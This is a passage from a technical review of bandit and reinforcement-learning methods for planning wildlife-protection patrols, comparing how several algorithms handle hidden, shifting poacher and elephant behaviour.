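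The results are more encouraging in simulations, which used a model of elephant movement calibrated with data from southern India and ran for 100 rounds of ten days each. When the elephants remembered where they had met guards, six guards following HERDS cut the average crop loss to 350 kg, compared with 650 kg under a fixed deployment. That loss was also about 30% lower than under FPL-UE. HERDS's final regret was 14% to 76% lower than FPL-UE's in every setting. HERDS took 40 to 50 rounds, or more than a year of raids, to get close to its best performance.

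### Learning how hidden targets respond

A defender can assume the form of the attackers' response but not its strength, without fixing the transition matrices or giving up a model altogether. *Robust Reinforcement Learning Under Minimax Regret for Green Security* gives ranges for the strength of deterrence and displacement, among other things, and looks for the patrol policy with the smallest worst-case regret. It repeatedly finds a good policy for the cases considered so far, then a case in which that policy does badly. Regret is how much worse a policy does than the best policy for the true strengths, when poachers respond to each as the model predicts. An alternating patrol would therefore get credit for the catches it makes possible.

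*Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Adversarial Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Unknown Transitions* (2024) assumes that the transition rules are unknown but fixed, while rewards can change arbitrarily from one episode to the next. *Online Learning of Whittle Indices for Restless Bandits with Non-Stationary Transition Kernels* (2025) lets the transition rules drift and estimates Whittle indices from a sliding window of recent rounds.

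*Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling in Episodic Restless Bandit Problems* (Jung and Tewari, 2019) studies a model close to the patrol problem. Each arm has two states and separate active and passive transition matrices, both unknown, and the learner sees only the arms it plays. Thompson sampling draws one set of matrices at random from those that fit the data so far, follows a plan for it, and then updates. Regret grows as $\sqrt{T}$. But the learner sees the played arms without error, and all arms restart at regular intervals, which a reserve cannot arrange.

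*Online Restless Bandits with Unobserved States* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) considers a learner who sees only rewards, not states. The learner's regret compared with the best policy of any kind still grows as $\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of rounds. However, the method assumes that the arms change independently, and the bound does not cover computing time. A defender who used the method for patrols would still have to plan for many targets at once.

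*Learning in Markovian bandits with non-observable states and constrained decision epochs* (Hira, Boone and colleagues, 2026) achieves regret that grows almost as slowly as log T by comparing the learner only with a policy that plays one arm forever. It also proves that no rule that rarely switches arms can reach log T itself without prior knowledge, because an arm may show its true value only after many plays in a row, and the learner doesn't know how many. The comparison is too easy for patrols because alternating between areas can work better than staying in one. At the ranger post, a patrol that stays in one area finds signs on 18% of days, while one that alternates between two such areas finds them on 34%.

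In *Explore-then-Commit for Nonstationary Linear Bandits with Latent Dynamics* (2026), Choi, Sattar and colleagues study a problem in which actions change the hidden state, as patrols do. The learner acts at random for a while, estimates how past actions affect current rewards, and then commits to a plan. A patrol post using this method could in principle also learn how patrolling one area affects what patrols find in another. But it would have to send patrols at random while it learned, and the method assumes that the hidden state responds linearly to actions.
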